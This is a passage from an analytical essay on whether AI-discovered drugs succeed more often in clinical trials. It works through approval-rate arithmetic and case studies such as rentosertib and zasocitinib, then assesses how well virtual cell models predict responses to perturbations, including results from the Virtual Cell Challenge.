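The volunteers don't have scarred kidneys, so the trial cannot show whether blocking the enzyme slows the scarring. It usually can't show how much of the drug reaches the kidney either, because doctors sample blood, not kidney tissue. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) make a similar point about cancer in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. AI has helped chemists attack some very difficult cancer targets, but they argue that designing a better molecule does nothing to answer the questions about efficacy and resistance behind most trial failures.

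Phase I gives only limited evidence even about safety. If none of the 60 volunteers suffers liver damage, the true risk could still be as high as about 5%, since a drug with that risk would have roughly a 5% chance of causing no cases in a group that size. Harms that take years to develop, or that affect only sick people, are even harder to detect. Torcetrapib got through its early trials and then caused about four extra deaths per 1,000 patients over a year and a half, an increase too small for any trial of 100 people to detect.

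Phase I cancer trials are a partial exception because the participants have cancer, and doctors can see whether their tumours shrink. A drug that passes may therefore have shown some sign of working. But these trials are small and usually have no comparison group, and a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

The phase I result also does little to settle whether reasoning or data limits drug development. On either view, AI should raise the phase I success rate, because data on the chemistry of drug-like molecules are plentiful. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, likewise warns against treating the 21 successes as proof that AI can solve the problems of clinical development.

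### The effect on approvals

Suppose AI raises the phase I success rate from 52% to 85% and changes nothing else. At the industry's 2011–2020 rates for the later stages, the likelihood of approval becomes:

0.85 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.129, or 12.9%

That is a substantial improvement on 7.9%, but 87 out of 100 candidates would still fail. Doubling the phase II success rate and leaving phase I at 52% would help more:

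0.52 × 0.578 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.157, or 15.7%

| Scenario | Likelihood of approval | Candidates entering phase I per approval | Candidates entering phase II per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2020 rates | 7.9% | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| Phase I success rises to 85% | 12.9% | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Every candidate passes phase I | 15.1% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Phase II success doubles to 57.8% | 15.7% | 6.4 | 3.3 |

Even if every molecule passed phase I, only 15.1% would be approved unless success rates in the later stages also improved. Doubling the phase II success rate alone would lead to a slightly higher approval rate.

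If more candidates pass phase I but the later success rates stay the same, a company still has to put 6.6 candidates through phase II for each approval (last column of the table). It saves money on discovery and phase I trials because it needs fewer candidates, but it saves nothing on the larger, more expensive later trials. Doubling the phase II success rate would halve the number of phase II programmes per approval. The number of phase III programmes per approval is about 1.9 in every row.

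BCG's researchers were more optimistic. They combined the AI molecules' phase I and II results with the industry's usual phase III success rate and concluded that the productivity of drug research could double, according to *Clinical Potential*. ProMarket calls BCG's conclusion from the same calculation "positive but modest". Both descriptions are defensible, because doubling a success rate of 7.9% would still leave more than 80% of candidates failing.

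Part of the doubling also comes from phase II, where the evidence is much weaker. With BCG's 87.5% for phase I and 40% for phase II, and the 2011–2020 rates for the remaining stages, the likelihood of approval would be 18.3%. With the industry's 28.9% for phase II instead, it would be 13.2%. The 40% comes from 4 successes among 10 molecules, a result BCG regarded as normal for the industry.

These calculations assume that the extra candidates passing phase I are as good as the others. If they are weaker, more of them will fail in phase II, and some of the gain will disappear. With phase I success at 85%, the phase II rate would have to fall from 28.9% to about 17.7% to cancel the gain. Such a large drop is unlikely, because IQVIA found that AI-enabled programmes do about as well in phase II as their peers.

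Programmes that select patients by a biomarker show how much a higher phase II success rate can matter. Singhera and colleagues cite an analysis of 2011–2020 in which the phase II success rate was 46.3% for these programmes and 28.3% for others, and the overall success rates were 15.9% and 7.6%. They caution that the biomarkers may not be the only reason for the difference. A company can select patients this way only if it knows which measurable feature predicts a response, and it can have a better molecule without knowing this.

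## Do AI-discovered drugs work in patients more often?

Nobody has shown that AI-discovered drugs help patients more often than other drugs do, but so few have finished phase II that even a large improvement could have gone undetected. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 4 of 10 drugs succeeded in phase II.

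BCG's researchers considered that 40% normal, but BioSpace reports that PitchBook compares it with a current industry average of 29%. By that comparison, the same four successes look like an improvement of more than a third. Even 29% may be too high a standard, because so many of the AI trials were in cancer.

With 4 successes among 10 drugs, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 17% to 69%. If AI-discovered drugs succeeded at the industry's 2011–2020 rate of 28.9%, about one in three samples of ten would have at least 4 successes. If AI had doubled the rate to 57.8%, about one in five samples would have 4 or fewer. The result is therefore consistent with both no effect and a doubling. Stańczak and Niazi take it as a sign that AI does not yet reduce the risk of choosing the wrong biology, and they may be right, but ten drugs are too few to show it.

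IQVIA's finding that AI-enabled programmes only match their peers in phase II is better evidence, though Roland says there are still too few phase III results to analyse. If about 30 AI-enabled programmes had finished phase II and the usual success rate was 29%, IQVIA's analysis would probably have detected a doubling of that rate, but would have had only an even chance of detecting a rise to 45%. Its finding would then count against a doubling but not against a moderate improvement. The analysis would have needed about 140 programmes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 40%.

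AI-discovered drugs would also succeed in phase II at an ordinary rate if AI were very good at chemistry and did nothing else. In IQVIA's group, AI was used less often to find the target than to design the molecule, and even less often to choose the disease or the patients. The drugs whose targets AI found would be the most informative group, but there are too few for percentages to mean much, so the evidence has to come from individual drugs.

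### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a fatal disease in which scar tissue slowly replaces working lung tissue. Insilico Medicine, an AI company based in Hong Kong, used AI both to choose a target for treating the disease and to design a drug, rentosertib.

An AI system first searched data on gene activity and identified TNIK, an enzyme that relays several of the signals prompting cells to make scar tissue. A second AI system then generated molecules to fit the enzyme by bonding to a part called the hinge and filling a deep pocket nearby. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for human trials, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

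Accounts differ on how new the target was. According to AIAIAI.FYI, a lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework*, however, calls TNIK a well-characterised target. Both can be true, since biologists can know an enzyme well without knowing that it matters in a particular disease.

After a phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico tested the drug in 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. For 12 weeks, each patient took a placebo, 30 milligrams of the drug once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day. They also kept taking their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

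Doctors track this disease by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of about 119 mL. Blood levels of several proteins involved in scarring also fell, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Fierce Biotech reports that the benefit grew with the dose, which would be less likely if the difference were due to chance.

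But each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes in lung capacity had a standard deviation of 180 mL, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would run from roughly zero to 240 mL. The headline figure also comes from the best of three doses, and picking the best result tends to exaggerate a drug's effect.

The trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. Some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. Coughing improved in the 60-milligram group, but the other quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The investigators asked for longer trials with more varied patients from around the world.

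Rentosertib's result is promising but not unusual for this disease, since other drugs for lung scarring have produced similar early results. *ERS Congress 2025*, a set of conference highlights, describes a trial of buloxibutid in which patients' lung capacity rose by 23 mL over 36 weeks while the controls' fell by 114 mL, a slightly larger gap than rentosertib's. Bexotegrast slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week phase II trial, and higher doses worked better, but its developer, Pliant, halted a larger trial in 2025 because of safety concerns.

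Insilico gave rentosertib to the first phase III patient in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, with the main results due around October 2029. It is large and long enough to correct the main weaknesses of the earlier trial, but it still recruits patients in only one country.

A success would be the best evidence so far that AI can find a good target. But it would be evidence from only one drug, and more than half of all phase III programmes succeed anyway.

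### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much further along in development. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays signals involved in inflammation. The biotech company Nimbus identified the molecule in 2020 after using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

The target, TYK2, already had strong support. People with certain variants that weaken TYK2 have a lower risk of psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb was already testing its own TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, in large trials. The FDA approved Sotyktu in 2022. That December, the drug company Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib for $4 billion in guaranteed cash after a successful phase II trial set off a bidding war, according to BioPharma Dive.

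In two phase III trials, one of which enrolled 1,108 people, 69% to 71% of psoriasis patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The drug also beat apremilast, an older pill, and met all 44 ranked secondary goals, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. Between 52% and 61% of patients improved by at least 90% on a standard scale, and over 90% of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60, according to AJMC (2026). The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

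Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison. Both drugs act on TYK2, so the difference must come from the molecule or its dose, not the choice of target. Takeda says zasocitinib is over a million times more selective for TYK2 than for related enzymes, which may let patients take enough to block TYK2 thoroughly without affecting the others. This is good evidence that careful molecular design can improve results in patients once the target is right.

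It is weaker evidence that the design needed AI, because a rival TYK2 drug, Alumis's envudeucitinib, did about as well. More than half of the patients on either drug improved by at least 90%, compared with 28% on first-generation TYK2 drugs, according to BioCentury's *Psoriasis paves the way for next-generation TYK2 inhibitors in autoimmunity*. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because only the 28% figure excludes the placebo response. Still, two companies made similar progress separately, so some of the improvement may be what one should expect from a second attempt at a target.

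People also disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an interview with the head of Takeda's programme, credits the drug's fit with the enzyme to "AI-driven design". But Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020. Much of the work was simulation, which calculates the forces between atoms from the laws of physics without having to learn them from past examples.

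Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* noted that AI's supporters were already citing Nimbus's drug as a success, although its makers did not market it as AI-designed. If people apply that label more readily to drugs that have worked, the reported success rate of AI-designed drugs will rise even if the drugs are no better.

A third candidate in phase III, GB-0895, resembles zasocitinib more than rentosertib because an approved drug already acts on its target. It is an antibody for severe asthma that blocks a protein called TSLP. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer, so that patients need an injection only every six months. The company plans to enrol 786 people in each of two trials, with results expected from late 2028. Success would again be stronger evidence that AI can design good molecules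 than that it can choose good targets.

### The drugs that failed

In two of the failures, AI had chosen the target or the disease. The company Recursion used AI to match existing compounds to new diseases. It matched one compound, REC-994, to a condition in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. Results from a mid-stage trial, reported in September 2024, showed that the drug was safe but gave little evidence that it worked, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*. Recursion shelved it and two other drugs in May 2025 while cutting costs after a merger. The company called the decision "data-driven", and the weak trial result makes that believable, though a richer company might have run another trial.

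Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to identify an ALS drug, VRG50635, that did not get beyond an early-stage trial. ALS is a hard test for any method, as Rothstein's team found with BIIB078, another ALS drug.

BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 did no better than a placebo in a phase IIa trial. BenevolentAI is best known for using AI to find targets, but it told Endpoints News that it had not used that approach for BEN-2293. If so, the failure is evidence about a molecule and a target that people chose. But the company made the distinction after the drug had failed, much as Exscientia did with DSP-1181.

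SGR-2921 was a leukaemia drug from Schrödinger, a company that sells software for simulating molecules. Schrödinger stopped developing it in August 2025 after two deaths linked to the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs. Deaths like these could come from blocking the drug's target in healthy cells, in which case even a perfect molecule for that target might have been too dangerous. They could also come from some other effect of the molecule, which a better molecule might have avoided.

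Exscientia also ended a phase I/II trial of a cancer drug, EXS-21546, after its modelling suggested that the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one would be too small. Andrew Hopkins, who then ran the company, called this a strategic decision to favour two better drugs and said the trial had not failed, because the full results were not yet in. Dropping a weak drug early is what AstraZeneca's managers should have done before 2010, but for patients the outcome is the same as if the trial had failed.

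At least one AI-discovered drug has failed in phase III. Sumitomo's schizophrenia drug, ulotaront, came from a search that used machine learning to sort compounds by their effects on mouse behaviour, without first choosing a target. When the drug missed its trial goals in 2023, Sumitomo blamed a high placebo response, according to MedCity News (2023). A large improvement among patients on placebo makes a real benefit harder to detect, but an ineffective drug would also have missed its goals, so Sumitomo's explanation is unproven.

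### Better molecules or better-known targets?

| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Approved drug with the same target and disease? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Molecule (disputed) | Yes, since 2022 | Succeeded in phase III |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Target and molecule | No | Promising in phase IIa, now in phase III |
| Ulotaront | Schizophrenia | Molecule | No | Failed in phase III |
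| REC-994 | Blood-vessel clusters in the brain | Disease, for an existing compound | No | Little sign of benefit in a mid-stage trial |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Molecule | No | No better than placebo in phase IIa |
| VRG50635 | ALS | Target | No | Stopped after an early trial |
| EXS-21546 | Cancer | Molecule | No | Dropped during phase I/II |
| SGR-2921 | Leukaemia | Molecule | No | Stopped after two deaths |

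Zasocitinib, the only drug in the table that has succeeded in phase III, is also the only one with the same target as an already approved drug for the same disease. This fits the view that success depends mainly on what people already know about the target. Schrödinger designed zasocitinib with Nimbus and also made SGR-2921, so similar design tools led to opposite results. But the two drugs had different targets and were tested in different diseases, and people with advanced leukaemia are far more fragile than most people with psoriasis.

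This pattern is weak evidence, though, because most drugs fail anyway. At the industry's 2011–2020 rates, a drug entering phase II has about a 17% chance of getting through both phase II and phase III, so six such drugs would all fail about one time in three. The six failures in the table are roughly what we would expect if AI made no difference, and would not be very surprising if it helped somewhat. Reporters also chose which of these drugs to write about, which favours famous companies and dramatic results.

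The TYK2 drugs suggest that a better molecule helps only if its target matters in the disease. Sotyktu worked because TYK2 was a good target, and zasocitinib, a better molecule aimed at the same target, worked better. Both would have failed if TYK2 had nothing to do with psoriasis. So an AI that designs molecules will probably improve on drugs that already work more often than it finds treatments for diseases that have none.

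Hopkins reached a similar conclusion from Exscientia's early setbacks. He told Endpoints News that better molecules were not enough to change the odds in the clinic and that companies also needed "better translational models", laboratory systems that more reliably predict what will happen in patients. His company had begun using more human tissue samples. His view carries some weight because Exscientia's business was designing molecules.

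The evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can choose targets better than people. Verge's drug is slight evidence that it can't, and rentosertib is slight evidence that it can. A fair test would compare a few dozen AI-chosen targets with new targets that people chose for the same diseases, but no such comparison exists.

### "Disappointingly limited"

In a 2026 review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Shaywitz and Scannell, called the evidence that AI has had a clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz explains that they applied a puzzle from the economist Robert Solow to AI in drug research. Solow had noticed computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

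According to Singhera and colleagues, Bender's team argue that most AI-derived programmes work on established biology and use chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. That would help explain the high success rate in phase I. It also makes the phase II result look worse, because drugs with well-studied targets should have an advantage there too. If AI programmes have easier targets and only match their peers, AI may be adding very little. However, a target can count as established because hundreds of laboratory papers describe it, even if no drug against it has ever helped patients.

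Bender's team also distinguish between testing a model and testing the process that uses it. Two models can have the same overall accuracy even though one is better at finding the few best compounds and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. A company gains nothing from either model if its managers choose the compounds they would have chosen without it. Clinical results could therefore be disappointing because companies used the AI's predictions badly, even if the predictions were good.

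Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, puts more of the blame on gaps in our knowledge of biology. Shaywitz reports her saying that the industry has become good at making keys, but often for the wrong locks. She has a commercial interest in this view, since insitro collects new data on human biology. Even so, her critics have few clinical results to cite against it. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and that very few of the resulting medicines have got past phase II.

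Primack and Rychlewski mention one late-stage use of AI, a personalised cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck. An algorithm reads the mutations in a patient's tumour and predicts which ones the immune system could attack. The companies then make an mRNA treatment for that patient and give it with an existing drug, Keytruda. They announced that their phase III trial had met its goals for keeping the cancer from returning and from spreading.

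This may be the best result so far for a treatment in which an algorithm chooses the targets. But the algorithm uses a measurement from each patient's tumour, and it picks several targets, so the treatment can still work if a few are wrong. Developers of a drug for ALS or lung scarring usually have neither advantage. The two companies also knew beforehand that Keytruda works by freeing the immune system to attack tumours.

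### Were the drugs designed with outdated AI?

Supporters of AI reply that the drugs tested so far came from much older systems. In *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, bearablylight suggests that drugs made with useful AI may not yet have had time to pass through the pipeline. The dates support this, since DSP-1181 entered trials in January 2020 and Nimbus identified zasocitinib that year, before AI could predict the structures of most proteins accurately. Companies now use large language models to rank targets and propose mechanisms from papers and patient data, which scientists used to do slowly by hand, but none of the drugs in the table began that way.

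So the early failures are weak evidence about what current AI can do, and even weaker about a much more capable system. The machine learning of 2018 or 2020 could find patterns in one kind of data, but it could not read the literature on a disease, notice that two results conflicted and work out why. Reasoning about scattered evidence may be what limits the choice of targets, and nobody had automated that reasoning when developers chose these drugs.

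The reply works better for some newer systems than for others. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has AI that can predict how a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it and can find pockets that are normally hidden. In *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Dubach calls it "plausible but unproven" that this will improve phase II results, and says the company was aiming to start its first trials in late 2026. Predicting binding more accurately does not show whether the protein causes the disease, but it could help indirectly if it let chemists make drugs for targets with strong genetic support that they could not reach before.

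Past promises are a reason for caution. Recursion's leaders once aimed to discover 100 clinical-stage candidates in the company's first ten years, but after about a decade they had four. Patrick Malone, a biotech investor, told Endpoints News that he expected AI to raise a drug's chance of approval from 5% to 6% or 7%, not to the 90% that the publicity would lead people to expect. His estimate was also a guess, and it applied to the AI of that time.

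It will take years to find out who is right. Insilico now takes an average of 13 months to get from starting a project to a candidate, according to *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the rentosertib trial. A company that began today at that speed would have a candidate in early 2028. It would then need perhaps a year for animal safety tests and the application to begin trials, several months for phase I, and up to two years for phase II. The first phase II results for a drug that used current AI from the start would arrive in about 2030 or 2031, and it would take dozens of such drugs to detect even a large improvement in the success rate.

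## How well can AI predict the effect of an untried intervention?

AI can predict some complicated things, such as the shapes of proteins and the paths of hurricanes. It is much worse at predicting how a living cell will respond when it is deliberately changed, and nobody has shown that it can reliably predict whether a new drug will help patients. Most of the difference seems to come from the data. According to Shaywitz, AI tends to do well when there are enough relevant observations, the goal is precise, and feedback is fast, cheap and trustworthy.

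### Proteins and hurricanes

A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein can stick to. A doctoral student can spend years finding the shapes of a handful of proteins in the laboratory. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published the shapes that its AI system AlphaFold had predicted for the proteins of the human body. According to the newsletter Transformer, human researchers had taken about 50 years to do half of that work.

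AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, rather than working them out from the laws of physics. Biologists had been storing structures in this archive in a standard format for decades. Proteins fold by the same rules in every species, so a structure from a bacterium can help to predict one from a person. Two proteins often fold the same way even if only 20–25% of their sequence matches, according to Deep Phenotype. Researchers could also check predictions against measured structures.

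Hurricanes are harder to predict in one respect, because the atmosphere is chaotic and a small error in today's measurements can grow into a large error in next week's forecast. AI has still improved the forecasts. AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model is as accurate three days ahead, on average, as earlier models were two days ahead. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. Part of one season is a small sample, but the complexity of the atmosphere has not prevented useful prediction.

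Weather forecasters have decades of records, and they learn within days whether they were right about a storm. Transformer points out that meteorologists can also describe the atmosphere with equations, whereas biologists don't know the rules that govern the body and can't even list everything in it. The equations help even an AI that learns from past weather, because meteorologists use them to fill the gaps between measurements in the records.

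AlphaFold and hurricane models don't have to predict the effect of an intervention. A hurricane model predicts what the atmosphere will do if people leave it alone, and its records cover thousands of days of undisturbed weather. A drug, by contrast, changes the system. Even with scans of a million scarred kidneys, we might not be able to tell whether the enzyme in our example causes the scarring or merely accompanies it. Perturbation data are more useful here because they record what happened when somebody intervened.

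### What a virtual cell model does

A virtual cell model is a program that predicts how a cell will respond to a deliberate change. The usual input is the activity of thousands of genes in undisturbed cells, plus the name of a gene to turn down or a drug to add. The model then predicts the activity of the same genes after the change. For our kidney disease, a researcher could enter data from scar-forming cells, select the gene for the enzyme as the one to turn down, and see whether the model predicts less activity in the genes that produce scar tissue.

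Much of the training data comes from Perturb-seq, a method in which researchers use a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in each of many cells. They then measure the RNA in every cell, which shows how active its genes are, and compare the results with cells in which they turned down no gene. The measurement kills the cell, so researchers can't observe the same cell before and after, and a model has to learn from differences between groups of cells.

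State, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute, therefore makes predictions for sets of cells rather than individual cells. It has two parts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026). The first learned to summarise a cell's condition from 167 million undisturbed cells. The second learned how that summary changes after an intervention, from more than 100 million perturbed cells in 70 cell lines (populations of cells, often from tumours, that keep growing in the laboratory). Arc reported that State beat every published method at predicting these changes.

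The drug company Xaira Therapeutics trained another large model, X-Cell, on data from more than 37 million cells. Its largest version has 4.9 billion parameters. Xaira reports that X-Cell can predict responses in immune cells taken directly from people, without having been trained on any perturbed cells of that kind.

### Competition from simple rules

A model can look accurate without having learned much biology, so researchers compare it with a simple rule. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models on cells in which researchers had switched on two genes at once. The simple rule added the effects of switching on each gene alone. If one gene raised the activity of a third gene by 2 units and the other raised it by 1, the rule predicted a rise of 3. All seven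 models made larger errors than the rule, according to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026).

The result is all the worse for the models because the rule, by definition, cannot predict an interaction, where two changes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. Predicting interactions is a large part of why anyone would want a sophisticated model.

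Defenders of deep learning reply that the tests used poor measures. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a later set of tests, cites a reply whose title includes the claim that such models "do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics". The choice of measure can matter. If turning down one gene noticeably changes 30 other genes out of 20,000, a model that predicts no change is right about 99.85% of the genes but misses all 30 of the changes a biologist would want to predict. *VCBench* (2026), another set of tests, notes that simple rules match or beat complex models in some settings, while measures that focus on the specific effects of a perturbation can favour deep learning.

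Newer results don't settle the argument. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Zelezniak, 2026) presents a simple linear model that splits each response into a part shared by many perturbations and a part specific to one. It predicted responses in unfamiliar cell lines better than existing methods that also used no outside biological knowledge.

Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania have the best result so far for deep learning across many kinds of intervention. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles and then on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. They subtracted the average response from the data, so the model had to learn how each case differs from the average. They compared the model with eight other methods, including a version of State, in 32 settings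 that the training had not covered.

Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so CellGemma's developers expressed each score as a share of the best achievable one. CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best published model of similar breadth. This is a clear advance over predicting the average, but CellGemma still missed about half of what a perfect model could predict. The developers ran the comparison themselves, which may have favoured their model.

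They also used CellGemma to plan experiments. CAR T cells are immune cells that doctors engineer to attack tumours carrying a particular marker, and some thyroid cancers carry too little of one such marker, GPNMB. The team simulated the effects of 15,000 compounds and of turning down nearly every gene, then tried some of the predicted interventions in real cells. They found compounds that raised GPNMB and helped CAR T cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. The model's training data had not included these interventions. This is good evidence that a virtual cell can suggest useful experiments, but measuring how much time it saves would require comparing its suggestions with those of experts or a random choice.

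### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Outside tests are more convincing because the developers don't know the answers in advance. Arc Institute has run a public contest since 2025, modelled on one that drove progress in predicting protein structures (*Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*).

In the first contest, Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Over 1,200 teams received some of the results and submitted predictions for the rest. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) reports that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines on every measure, though they had improved at telling perturbations apart and finding the affected genes.

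Almost every entry did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes. The scoring did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One of these gave higher scores for larger predicted changes, even if the pattern stayed the same. High scores in 2025 therefore depended partly on understanding the contest's rules. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes a much simpler model that also ranked highly.

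Arc made the second contest harder and scored it on six measures. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams received data on undisturbed cells from new cell lines and a list of genes to turn down, but no examples of how those cells respond when a gene is turned down. Teams could also use any other data they had. Three cell lines were for practice and another three were for the final test.

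The results came out in November 2026. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that a team from Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.440. The second team scored 0.335, and the seventh was 0.020 behind the second. The leading teams had converged on looking up what happened when the same gene was turned down in other cells, then adjusting the answer to suit the new cells. Xaira's team, which came third, combined X-Cell's predictions with measured responses.

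This approach was possible because researchers had already turned down 298 of the 300 genes in two other cell lines. The contest therefore fairly tests whether a known effect carries over from one kind of cell to another, but it shows little about how well AI can predict what happens when someone turns down a gene for the first time.

Even so, the models had trouble predicting how responses differ between cell lines. In the ten best entries in the practice round, the predicted responses of different lines to the same change had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, where 1 means identical patterns. The measured similarity was 0.55. Noise probably explains some of the gap, since random errors make two measurements look less alike. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, notes that perturbation effects often fail to repeat well between experiments. But David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said that the models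 don't yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

The models also predicted too many effects. In the practice data, turning down one gene typically caused significant changes in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. At most about one in eleven of those predictions could have been right. Scores were also lower for a line of brain-tumour cells, in which one change typically affected 102 genes, than for the other two final lines, in which it typically affected 25 and 32.

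The ranking gives some support both to the view that data limits prediction and to the view that reasoning does. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 disease-related cell lines. The company sells equipment for collecting such data, so it has an interest in that explanation, but its large lead makes the explanation plausible. However, the second-placed team was two independent researchers with no laboratory. They collected 222 public datasets from 128 studies and spent much of their effort making them comparable. They beat Xaira, which had far more private data, so careful analysis can find information in existing results that other teams miss.

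### How much data would be enough?

Daphne Koller, the founder of insitro, estimates in Deep Phenotype how many experiments it would take to measure every human cell type directly. People have about 19,400 genes that code for proteins. One survey of human tissues found 475 cell types, so turning down each gene in each type gives:

19,400 × 475 = 9.2 million conditions

Koller rounds this to 10 million. She compares it with the roughly 10,000 distinct perturbations that researchers have measured in fewer than a hundred cellular contexts, nearly all of them cell lines. She concludes that the data fall short by a factor of about a thousand, and thinks this conclusion would hold even if every figure were off by a factor of a hundred.

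The estimate depends heavily on what one counts:

| What researchers would measure, or have measured | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| Each gene in 475 cell types | 9.2 million |
| Each gene in 3,000 cell types, roughly the number of terms in a standard catalogue | 58 million |
| Each pair of genes in 475 cell types | 89 billion |
| Each gene in the two cell lines of Xaira's 2025 dataset | 39,000 |
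| Each gene in the 16 contexts of Xaira's 2026 dataset | Up to 310,000 |

Koller's factor of a thousand compares the number of perturbations with the number of combinations of a perturbation and a cell type. If Xaira's 2026 dataset covers nearly every gene in all 16 contexts, it alone contains about 310,000 combinations, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 30. A hundredfold error could eliminate that shortfall. Illumina's atlas and the 235 cell lines behind CellGemma now also exceed her figure for contexts.

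But cell lines are often poor substitutes for the cells in a patient, and 475 cell types is a minimum. The same cell can respond differently depending on disease, dose and time. Three doses, three time points, and healthy and diseased versions of each cell would multiply 9.2 million by 18. Drugs that work by affecting two genes at once would require the much larger number for pairs.

Other assumptions make the task easier. Each cell type uses only some of its genes, and turning down an already silent gene should do very little. Drug developers also don't need to know about every cell, and Koller accepts that they can make medicines with models of particular diseases. For our kidney pill, a good model of the few cell types involved in scarring might be enough, along with some way to check for harm elsewhere.

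A low share of measured cases does not by itself rule out good predictions. The most important question is whether models can generalise to the unmeasured ones. AlphaFold succeeded even though biologists had measured almost none of the 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences for a protein of only 100 amino acids, because the same folding rules apply to all of them. If cells also share most of their rules, researchers may need only a few measurements in each new cell type. An extended version of Zelezniak's model adapts to a new cell line with as few as ten measured perturbations. At ten per type, covering 475 types would take only 4,750 experiments.

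The 2026 contest suggests that models can already predict the part of a response that cell types share, but often miss the part specific to one cell type. The specific part matters because a drug should affect diseased cells without harming the rest of the body.

DNA may help fill some of the gap, because nearly all of a person's cells have the same genome and differ in which parts they use. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind model that takes a stretch of DNA and a cell type and predicts how a genetic variant changes gene activity in that type of cell. At a threshold where 90% of its positive predictions were correct, it found twice as many of the variants known to change gene activity in particular cell types as earlier methods. The model learned largely from undisturbed cells,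 so it does not need a new perturbation experiment for every cell type. But predicting what a variant does to nearby genes is easier than predicting how the whole cell will react.

Researchers will soon have much more data. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced a $1.8 billion programme with the US government, Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta to produce open data for such models. The total appears to include more than $500 million that the government had already spent on datasets.

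### From a cell to a patient

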